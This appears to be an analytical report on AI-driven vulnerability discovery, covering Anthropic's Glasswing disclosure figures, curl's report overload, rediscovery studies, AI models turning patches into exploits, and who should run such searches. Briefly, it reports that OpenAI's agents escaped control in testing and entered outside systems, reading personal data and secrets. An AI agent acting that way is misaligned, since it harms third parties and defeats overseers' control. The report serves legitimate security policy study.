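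Garrity took the 217 from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings with most details withheld until the disclosure deadline passes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the ledger with the dashboard and found that the dashboard's larger figure, 629, includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to Anthropic. Garrity found 15 new fixes since September, while the dashboard's total rose by 208. Garrity had already pointed out in September that the two lists didn't match (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Anthropic could settle the matter by reconciling them.

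The 0.6% also measures fixes against candidates that nobody has checked and that maintainers have mostly never seen, so the 12% is a fairer measure of how maintainers have responded. Neither figure includes the fixes that Glasswing's partners made to their own software. Mozilla made 271 fixes in one version of Firefox, which is more than Garrity's total.

Anthropic has marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates because they match other findings of its own. Garrity interprets these duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws before Anthropic reports them, but Anthropic withdraws findings that match already known flaws instead of marking them as duplicates. It has withdrawn 419 entries for this and other reasons.

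Duplicates still waste maintainers' time. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. By November it had lowered the total to 3,225, after excluding duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. Roughly a third of the unreviewed reports may therefore have been duplicates or withdrawn findings.

Garrity has better evidence that delays matter. By September, the ledger included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them about the flaws. According to VulnCheck, AISLE found one of these, in the encryption library OpenSSL, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

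VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its figures match Anthropic's published records, and the dispute is mainly about how to interpret them.

### How accurate the reports are

Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they had reviewed by November, up from 90.8% in May. They had reviewed only 17% of all candidates, so the rate may not apply to the rest. The rate also includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as those in code attackers can't normally reach.

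Maintainers and Claude disagree much more about severity. Among the findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. Anthropic says this is because maintainers often have their own rules for severity, which Claude can't see. That is reasonable, but a maintainer deciding what to fix first will use those rules, so Claude's rating may be little help.

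The dashboard shows that Claude and the outside firms gave the same severity rating in 88% of 1,868 cases. This figure probably overstates their agreement, because it covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first. Of the flaws that Claude had rated high or critical and reviewers had confirmed as real by May, the reviewers rated only 69% high or critical.

### Anthropic's explanations for the low number of patches

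In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why so few flaws had patches.

The first was that most of the reports were recent and the maintainers still had much of their 90 days left. This was reasonable at the time, but by November the 90 days had run out for all 1,596 flaws reported by May. Even if all 629 patches had been for these flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch. The true share could be lower if many of the early reports were duplicates. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high and critical flaws had passed their deadline, and gave the maintainers another 30 days before it would publish them.

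Anthropic's second reason was that it misses some fixes because maintainers release them without an announcement. This is probably true, but it is hard to tell how many. VulnCheck has found 442 CVEs that it attributes to Anthropic, while the dashboard counts 230. Some of the extra CVEs may come from separate work, such as Anthropic's search of Firefox. The 442 is also lower than Anthropic's own count of 629 patches, so it doesn't show that the 629 is too low.

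The third reason, that maintainers are overloaded, has the most support. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to slow down so they had time to design patches. The falling reply rate also fits this. Anthropic reported in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that already had a patch, so the typical wait is longer.

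Anthropic has a backlog too. Its reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but it had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports after review. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known. Anthropic says many others are real, but it has not had the capacity to report them.

### What the reports are like for curl's maintainers

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the security team for curl, a data-transfer tool, worked before the recent increase in reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, and six colleagues received three or four reports a week. Most did not describe a security problem, but assessing a report could take from hours to several days and usually involved several people.

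At the start of 2026, Stenberg was still complaining about the poor quality of AI-written reports, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. By October, the number of reports had also become a problem. The team received about ten a day for several days, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026). That is about twenty times the rate of a year earlier.

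Some of the reports were valuable. In October, curl released a version that fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a record for a single release. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team brought the release forward by a few weeks because one flaw was of high severity. Curl had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021. It is unclear how many of the 24 flaws were found with AI, but AISLE's AI system had also been finding flaws in curl over the previous year.

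Each fix also creates more work. Stenberg had to adapt the fixes for three older versions of curl, which took 55 patches, according to the 16 October issue of *Daniel's week* (2026).

This mixture of good and bad reports may be harder to handle than obviously bad reports alone, because the team has to assess every report to avoid missing a real flaw. Stenberg says the team can't ignore AI-written reports. The team had thirteen more confirmed vulnerabilities to fix by 24 October, ten days after the release.

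On 26 October, curl began handling reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the "avalanche" of reports was the only reason for the change and that all the key maintainers were overloaded. Over 90% of reports in recent years had been below high severity, so the team now keeps very few private. Anyone can help assess the public reports, but attackers can also read them before a patch exists.

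Curl then joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers the model's findings without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as intended for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Less than two weeks before they applied, Curl's maintainers had called themselves overloaded.

Anthropic sent curl 45 reports in early November. The curl team had published 34 of them by the time of VulnCheck's review. It had decided that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. So 24% of the assessed reports were vulnerabilities, compared with 94.2% in Anthropic's reviews.

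The difference has at least two possible causes. Curl's maintainers had already searched their code with several AI tools, so there were probably fewer flaws left to find. The two rates also measure different things. An outside firm may count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer considers it harmless, while curl treats such a report as an ordinary bug (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). One project can't show how accurate OSS Scanner is in general, but curl's results suggest Anthropic's rate is a poor guide to how many reports a maintainer will find useful.

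### Companies that fix their own code

Companies can patch their own code without waiting for volunteers. Customers of Claude Security had patched 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code within three weeks, while volunteers had patched 97 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic found in open-source software by the same date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives another example. The 18,000 fixes are almost 29 times the number of open-source patches that Anthropic knows of, though an internal issue may be a minor setting rather than a flaw in code.

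Volunteers can fix a large share of the flaws that AI finds, at least on a small scale. KIberblick, which runs its own AI search of open-source projects, says that 15 projects have fixed 80% of the 120 findings it reported to them. KIberblick averaged eight reports per project and Anthropic averaged 7.5, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain Anthropic's much lower fix rate.

KIberblick credits its practice of verifying each finding and sending proof that the maintainer can follow. It may also have chosen projects that receive fewer reports from others. Anthropic could help test KIberblick's explanation by publishing separate patch rates for its reviewed and unreviewed reports.

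### The wider increase in vulnerabilities

Anthropic's reports account for little of the increase in recorded vulnerabilities. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) puts the number recorded in 2026 at more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI but traces only about 0.5% of the year's CVEs to Anthropic. Maintainers would therefore still have far more reports than before even if Anthropic stopped sending them.

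Large companies are releasing more patches in response. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume. TNW reports that Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches. Few volunteer projects have the staff to do the same.

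The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If the total number of vulnerabilities has doubled, attackers are therefore exploiting about twice as many as before. VulnCheck knows of attacks that used two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the usual rate. These numbers are too small, and many of the flaws too recent, to conclude that Anthropic's findings are less useful to attackers.

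The low share also means maintainers could prevent most attacks by fixing a small number of flaws first, if they knew which ones attackers would use. Severity ratings are supposed to help identify those flaws, so it matters that Claude and the maintainers disagree on them so often.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Anthropic's main remedy has been to have six outside firms check reports before maintainers see them. This has helped it send four times as many reviewed reports as in May. But its models find candidate flaws faster than people can check them, and the number of candidates without outside review grew from about 21,000 to 31,600 between May and November. The firms can't fully replace a maintainer's judgement about which bugs matter to the project. Anthropic is also supporting Alpha-Omega's work to help maintainers triage reports themselves.

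Better evidence supports sending a patch with the report. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet, maintainers had accepted 69% of the patches by November. Including patches may not fully explain that rate, because people also checked every finding before reporting it. Anthropic includes a patch with its reports where possible.

Unchecked patches can make matters worse. Curl has received many more AI-assisted changes since September, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand what they are submitting. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposals.

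Money could pay for more of the maintainers' time, but most of what Anthropic has offered is credits for using Claude. Its earlier donations came to only $4 million, according to SecurityWeek. Its August fund of credits supports patching, automated scanning and designs that prevent whole classes of attack, according to TNW (2026). Such designs could lead to fewer reports in future.

Some maintainers have asked for slower disclosure. Anthropic agrees on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of findings, but has not published evidence that this leads to more patches. At the same time, it is cutting its deadline for serious flaws to 30 days because of the growing risk that others will find the same flaws. From January 2027, if a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

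A shorter deadline doesn't give overloaded maintainers more time or staff. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the overdue flaws have already gone unfixed past a deadline three times as long as the new one. Unless maintainers get more help, the new deadline may mainly lead Anthropic to publish more flaws before they are patched.

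## Does finding flaws first make software safer?

Finding and fixing a flaw protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. If nobody else would have found it, publishing the fix may do harm by showing attackers where the flaw was. Security researchers were already arguing about this trade-off in 2004. AI increases both the benefit and the risk of fixing flaws, because it helps attackers find flaws and turn patches into attacks.

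### The case against looking for flaws

Rescorla's paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which was circulating by 2004, compared two ways a flaw can come to light. If a defender finds it first, attacks begin when the patch comes out and continue until people have installed it. If an attacker finds it first, secret attacks take place until a defender notices, and then public attacks follow as in the first case.

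Finding the flaw first therefore saves users from the secret attacks. But it also brings on the public attacks, which might never have happened if the defender had kept quiet. Let p be the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw later. Disclosing the flaw reduces the expected harm only if:

p × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

If the secret attacks do half as much harm as the public ones, p has to be more than two-thirds. Rescorla expected the secret attacks to do less harm than the public ones, because few attackers would know about the flaw and the secret would probably leak. One estimate is that it would leak after about a month.

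Rescorla had no direct measurement of p, so the paper looked at whether software was running out of flaws. The fewer flaws a program has, the more often two people searching it will find the same one. The rate at which people found flaws in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, did not clearly fall over several years. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, and found a clear fall for only one of the four years. Even an analysis that exaggerated any decline suggested that people took about 2.5 years to find half of the flaws. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show enough benefit to justify the effort.

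Rescorla's result is weak evidence that looking for flaws is a waste of time. The database he used had many errors, and he could not measure how hard people were searching. A steady rate of discovery could mean that flaws were not running out, or that they were getting scarcer while more people looked for them.

Rescorla also assumed that people find flaws in random order. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Simon (2004) objected that in his experience other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that needed more study.

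### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often flaws are rediscovered. The answer mattered to governments because they keep some zero-days for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a government acting in good faith would seldom disclose a flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined a private group's collection of about 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. It estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone else finds its flaw and makes it public. A quarter lasted about 18 months or less, and another quarter more than nine years.

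In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered.

| Flaws | Study | Rediscovered within about three months | Within a year |
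|---|---|---|---|
| Private collection of zero-days | Ablon and Bogart | 0.87% | 5.76% |
| Chrome | Herr and colleagues | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Android | Herr and colleagues | 20.2% | 21.9% |

The rates differ partly because the two studies drew their flaws from different sources. RAND's came from a group that wanted working exploits and may have searched differently from people who report flaws publicly. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the software's developers. Those developers pay for reports, which probably led more people to search the same code. Herr and colleagues also point out that RAND's data are secret, so outsiders can't check them.

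Neither study measured how often attackers find a flaw that a defender already knows about. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would have missed an attacker who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues mostly counted reports from people who wanted the flaw fixed, and only until a patch came out, because after that nobody has much reason to report it.

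The records were also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. The flaw had gone unnoticed for years until the two groups found it, which fits Simon's view that people tend to find the same flaws at about the same time.

### Why AI may make rediscovery more common

Herr and colleagues argue that when a tool for finding flaws is widely available, attackers are more likely to use it too. AI models are now such tools. Two people who use the same model to search the same program will probably find some of the same flaws, and Anthropic's searches have produced more than 1,600 duplicates.

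Models also make systematic searches cheaper. In the mailing-list discussion, Rescorla (2004) quoted Arnold Reinhold's warning that criminals and hostile governments could hire programmers where labour was cheap and stockpile flaws. An attacker with a capable model needs far fewer programmers to do this.

There is little direct evidence of how much rediscovery has increased. Other people had also reported two of the 14 CVEs that OpenAI listed in March 2026. That is 14%, close to the rate Herr and colleagues found, but 14 flaws are too few to show a trend. Rediscovery may be more common in software that many people attack, as the withdrawals from the Firefox part of the Pwn2Own contest suggest.

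Past discovery rates are also a poor guide to future ones. The OpenBSD flaw that Carlini and colleagues described had survived for 27 years, so the chance of someone finding and reporting it in any given year was presumably low. The chance of someone finding such a flaw is much higher once attackers can run the same kind of search.

### How a patch helps attackers

Users used to have more time to install a patch before attackers exploited the flaw it fixed. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

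In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn recent patches into exploits. They switched off the models' cyber safeguards and used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the core of Windows.

| Result | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Claude Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
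| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla's fixes had been visible in its public code for a median of 19 days before users received them. Microsoft's automatic service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of their devices. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

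The Windows result also weakens an old argument for fixing flaws quietly. Rescorla suggested that companies with secret source code might be able to include a fix in a routine update without revealing the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded without the source code, although it had Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14. An organisation that uses such ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore leave itself exposed.

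Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that writing an exploit is only part of an attack. An attacker must also find targets, reach them and avoid detection. The Firefox exploits worked only against the JavaScript engine by itself, as in Anthropic's earlier tests.

But attackers are already using AI this way. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the investment firm a16z, describes a campaign against print-management software in August and September 2026. One person used several hundred AI agents to exploit two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents used a cheap open-weight model, so restricting access to the best models would not have prevented the attack.

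In November, Google reported finding an attackers' AI system that studies patches and writes exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), the system exploited patched flaws without human input.

Attackers may sometimes not need the patch. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw well before the public patch, with only a rough idea of what it was about. This makes it risky for maintainers to hint that a fix is coming, even if they keep the details private.

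Google's longer-term figures are harder to interpret. The average time between a patch and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means the attack came before the patch. Google's *M-Trends 2026* concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

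Most of that fall came before models could write difficult exploits by themselves, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. The figures cover only flaws that attackers used, but they show that attackers find many flaws without a patch to reveal them, which is a reason for defenders to find them first. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is now measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

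### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a defender finds a flaw in a widely used program and the maintainer publishes a patch. Three quantities determine whether this helps:

- q is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw unaided.
- r is the chance that they attack it after disclosure.
- u is the share of users who are still unpatched when the attack comes.

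Assume that an attack does equal harm to every exposed user. The expected share of users harmed is q if the defender does nothing and r × u if the defender discloses the flaw, so the gain from disclosure is q − r × u.

| Situation | q | r | u | Gain | Expected effect per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers rarely find or use the flaw | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.3 | +0.046 | About 5 fewer harmed |
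| AI helps attackers exploit the patch | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.10 | 10 more harmed |
| AI also helps attackers find the flaw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.35 | 35 fewer harmed |

In the first row, q is close to RAND's yearly rate of rediscovery, and r matches the 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. The other values are invented. They show that AI can make disclosure harmful if it only helps attackers use patches, and very valuable if it also helps them find flaws.

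Faster patching helps too. If only 10% of users in the second row were still unpatched, the gain would be zero instead of −0.10.

The first row is probably the most accurate for an average flaw. With q at 0.05 and u at 0.3, disclosure does net harm only if r is above about 0.17, 12 times the current average. But attackers prefer serious flaws in popular software, so r is much higher for those.

The second row could describe such flaws as long as attackers can exploit patches more easily than they can find subtle flaws. The August campaign is direct evidence that AI is raising r, but there is less evidence so far that it is raising q. That could change quickly once attackers have models as good at finding flaws as those defenders use.

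### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that attackers who find a flaw unaided will harm every user, an assumption that favours disclosure. Rescorla expected a small group to know about the flaw, and such a group might attack only a few valuable targets. If the attacks harmed a tenth of users, the result in the third row would fall from +0.35 to −0.10. But the harm to each victim could be greater, because the attackers would choose their victims carefully.

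q also depends on the period measured. In RAND's collection, other people found and published less than 1% of the flaws within 90 days but 40% over 14 years. Rescorla argued that harm in the distant future should count for less than harm today, and discounted future harm by 3% to 12% a year.

Another defender might find the flaw and publish it a month later. Staying silent would then only delay the risk from the patch. Such rediscovery becomes more likely as more people search with AI, so the example may overstate the harm from disclosure.

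The example assumes that a patch exists, but maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. If someone publishes a flaw before it is patched, u is 1, and users can protect themselves only by other means, such as switching off the affected feature.

Fixing one flaw may also make little difference if attackers can easily find another. Ablon and Bogart note that the low rate of rediscovery could mean either that flaws are hard to find or that there are so many that people rarely find the same one. If flaws are that plentiful, a defender would need to fix most of the flaws in a program, or remove a whole type of flaw, to make attacks much harder.

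Finally, the example leaves out the cost of the search and what people learn from it. Rescorla mainly criticised the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw, and accepted that research into new kinds of flaw and automatic ways of finding them might be worthwhile.

### Whether defenders gain in the long run

Anthropic expects models to let developers build much more secure software by catching bugs before release, but warns of a risky period while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also predicts that defenders will gain the advantage in the long term.

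The example supports part of this argument. If a developer fixes a flaw before release, no user is exposed to it. That makes u zero, so there is a gain of q and no loss. Defenders have this advantage only for new code that they search before release.

Fuzzers are the closest precedent, because attackers and defenders can both use them. Google's ClusterFuzz tests Chrome and automatically reports the flaws it finds. Members of the Chrome security team told Herr and colleagues that its purpose is to find flaws before attackers do. Fuzzing has become a routine part of defence, which is encouraging, but it did not make flaws rare. Herr and colleagues counted 1,798 high- and critical-severity flaws in Chrome's main public version between 2009 and 2017. Nobody knows how many there would have been without fuzzing. An important difference between models and fuzzers is that models can also write exploits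 for the flaws they find.

### Whether flaws will run out

Defenders would gain most if they could find nearly all the flaws in important software. Recent experience with curl suggests this is hard, and that many flaws can remain after a search finds few. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl in the spring of 2026, but curl's October release fixed 24.

Some of these flaws may have been in new code. But if many were old, the spring search had exhausted only the flaws that the tools of the time could find. Better models could keep finding more for years, which would help whichever side searched with them first.

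New code also adds flaws. Ablon and Bogart cite an estimate of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and 10 to 100 times fewer after thorough review. Only some of these bugs are vulnerabilities. AI could reduce the number of flaws by making thorough review cheaper, or increase it by producing far more code. For example, if AI tripled the amount of new code and halved the number of flaws per line, developers would still create 50% more flaws. It is unclear which effect will be larger.

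Xiao and colleagues argue that reducing the number of flaws in software would have a more lasting benefit than patching them faster. One way is to rewrite important software in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors. This protects users even from flaws that nobody has found, but it does not prevent logic errors.

### Devices that nobody updates

Many devices get updates late or never. RAND found in another report that mobile phones get minor updates every 20 days on average, and industrial control systems every 178 days. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if the vendor no longer updates the product. Xiao and colleagues note that medical devices and internet-connected household products can also be difficult to patch.

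For a device that never gets the patch, u stays at 1 and the gain from disclosure is q − r, which is −0.45 with the values in the second row of the example. Disclosure helps such a device only if attackers were more likely to find the flaw unaided than they are to attack it after reading about it. The same patch can therefore protect phones while making an old factory controller that runs the same code less safe.

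Owners of such devices need protection that doesn't depend on a patch. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec says organisations should assume that attackers will exploit their systems (Coker, 2026, *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*). Owners can disconnect old devices from the internet, limit what else an attacker could reach from them, and replace those that can no longer receive updates.

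## Should AI developers do this work themselves?

Even where finding flaws makes software safer, someone other than the AI developer could look for them. The developer could give software makers access to its strongest model, pay independent researchers or leave the work to governments. Anthropic and OpenAI already share much of the work with others, so the dispute is mostly about how much of the searching, storing and reporting they should do themselves.

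### The case for developers

A developer has its strongest model before anyone else does. Anthropic started Project Glasswing because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Judging by its researchers' forecast in May, defenders would have 7 to 13 months from the April announcement before equally capable models were widely available.

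However, anyone given early access to the model also gets most of the head start. Anthropic's search procedure needs little more than a container and a short instruction, and Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws while testing a model shared with it early. A developer still has to do some searching itself, because it must try a model on difficult targets to tell whether the model is too dangerous to release. After that, the head start is a better reason for sharing the model early than for running a large search in-house.

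Trials on real code also turn up flaws that somebody can fix, as when GPT-5.5 found a Firefox flaw during a safety test, whereas a benchmark of old flaws mostly produces a score. Testing on current software does leave the developer with new zero-days, and somebody has to check and report each one. But ignoring them leaves users exposed to anyone who finds the same flaws with a similar model. Developers should therefore report what their tests find, though this doesn't oblige them to search many more projects.

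AI developers also have money, which most open-source projects lack. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, lists what companies could usefully provide: computing and tools, professional help with triage, and time from their own expert staff. Most of Anthropic's funding is credits, which mainly cover computing, but maintainers need people more.

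Anthropic uses outside firms for triage, and OpenAI works with the security firm Trail of Bits on Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits counts 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases, about two-thirds of them confirmed, and 466 fixes that projects have accepted. This shows that a developer can support useful work without controlling every step.

The moral argument is that AI developers create part of the danger and so should help fix it. A volunteer who maintains a software library for video did not ask for a model that can attack it. Software makers share the responsibility because they wrote the flaws, but AI developers have made those flaws easier to find and exploit.

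The moral argument supports a contribution from developers, but they could contribute money and staff without choosing the targets or holding the results. A critic could object that a company shouldn't create a danger and then sell protection from it, and should delay its next model instead. However, delay by one company would not stop its competitors or remove models that people have already downloaded.

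### The case against developers

Defensive work could make models better at attacking, which is a serious objection to training a model specially for security. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has such training, carried out nearly all requests for advanced attack techniques in the company's tests, while the general model carried out almost none.

The objection is much weaker against searches with a finished model, because the model doesn't learn from a search unless the developer later trains it on records of that search. A developer could promise not to do that and let an outsider check. Refusing defensive work also wouldn't keep models harmless if Anthropic is right that their skill at finding vulnerabilities comes largely from general progress in programming.

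A large collection of unpatched flaws, such as Anthropic's backlog of confirmed findings, would be valuable to a thief. In OpenAI's July incident, the company's own agents read many of its stored secrets, which showed that an AI developer's internal systems can be vulnerable.

Software companies and governments hold unpatched flaws too, so moving the work elsewhere wouldn't remove this risk. A developer can reduce it by searching for flaws no faster than it can report them. Anthropic has let its backlog grow, which is a good reason to spend more of its budget on checking and reporting flaws before it searches for more.

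Critics also suspect that the announcements are advertising. *Whack a Mole on Steroids* (Security Boulevard, 2026) describes Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos as partly a "carefully calibrated marketing exercise", and points out that other companies' models have comparable abilities. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but he thought the caution was justified, partly because of what maintainers were saying. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, had said that AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong but had recently become good and real.

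A claim can be true even if it is also good publicity. Verification is the more practical problem, because outsiders can't check the severity of thousands of unpublished flaws, and maintainers often rate them as less severe than Claude does. Developers' announcements would be more convincing if they started with the number of flaws that maintainers had accepted and fixed, then gave the number of candidate flaws.

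Selective access also gives a private company power over its customers' competitors. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because a security firm's success now depends partly on which models it can use. The two companies earn money from restrictions they justify on safety grounds, and both were considering selling shares to the public.

If access to a model is limited, somebody has to choose who gets it, and starting with the makers of browsers and operating systems protects the most people. A patch for Firefox helps a hospital in Kenya as much as a bank in New York. This argument is weaker for software that only one organisation uses, such as a water company's control system, because searching other organisations' software doesn't help its owner. The argument also doesn't justify leaving the choice to a company that profits from it.

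The July incidents raise the question of whether these companies can be trusted with such work. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some of the agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

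A search of open-source code is easier to contain than these tests were, because the agent needs a copy of the program but no internet connection. AISI, a public body, also lost control of a test, so moving the work to government would not guarantee safety. But any organisation that holds details of unpatched flaws must admit its mistakes promptly, and outsiders discovered several of OpenAI's incidents before the company disclosed them. Outside audits are therefore a reasonable condition for letting a developer keep a large store of unpatched flaws.

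### Who else could do it

Software makers are the best choice where they have enough staff. They know what their code is supposed to do, can release a fix without anyone's permission and don't have to tell another company about the flaw. But volunteer maintainers can't do the work of a security department, and some old software has no maintainer.

Independent researchers can compare several companies' models and have less reason to exaggerate any one model's abilities. KIberblick's small project had 80% of its findings fixed, a much higher rate than Anthropic's. But independent researchers depend on AI developers for access to the strongest models, and researchers who sell security services have their own commercial interests.

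A shared body could reduce both problems. In June, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, which has a common response team and a single process for disclosing flaws in important open-source software. The foundation says Akrites's founding members, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, contribute engineers and money. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing.

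Some open-source developers worry about duplication. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), Albert Veli warned that Akrites could create a process parallel to an existing private list where makers of Linux systems coordinate fixes. Following two sets of rules would do little to help maintainers who already receive too many reports.

Governments can bring together companies that would not otherwise share information. The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, coordinates searches so that several organisations don't report the same flaw, and helps decide which patches are most urgent. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CPO Magazine reports that Gold Eagle's reporting platform was already collecting reports of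 flaws in its early stages.

The main objection to a government clearinghouse is that governments also use zero-days for spying. The order that created Gold Eagle gives the National Security Agency (NSA), which does such spying, a role in setting it up, and does not bar agencies from keeping flaws for their own use. A foreign software company may therefore prefer to receive a report directly from the finder.

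The remaining option is to give many more defenders access to strong models and let them search their own software. OpenAI leans more towards this option. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) refers to "democratizing AI-powered defense", and its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) adds that access should increase with trust and safeguards. Wider access avoids a central store of flaws, but every new user could misuse the models.

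### Gated release and identity checks

Gated release means giving a powerful model to selected users before or instead of the public. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and offered Claude Mythos 5, a model of the same class, only to approved organisations. Fable 5 passes many security questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model.

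Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The rules that Anthropic published in October set three levels.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
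| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applicant must show a physical government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company's testing team needs more, such as evidence of its security programme and people with recognised qualifications. Applicants for the two higher levels must also confirm that they do background checks. Anthropic normally keeps records of members' use to look for abuse. It bans some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

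These checks make it harder to use a false name and give Anthropic someone to hold responsible, but they don't show what an approved person will do later. They also favour established organisations. A skilled independent researcher can use Defense Access to confirm a flaw but can't apply for the level meant for writing exploits, even though a working exploit is often the best way to convince a maintainer.

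Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It needs that power to stop an attack quickly. But for a hospital's security team, losing access during an emergency could be as harmful as the misuse Anthropic is trying to prevent. An outside appeal process would help correct mistaken decisions, but probably not fast enough for emergencies.

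### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

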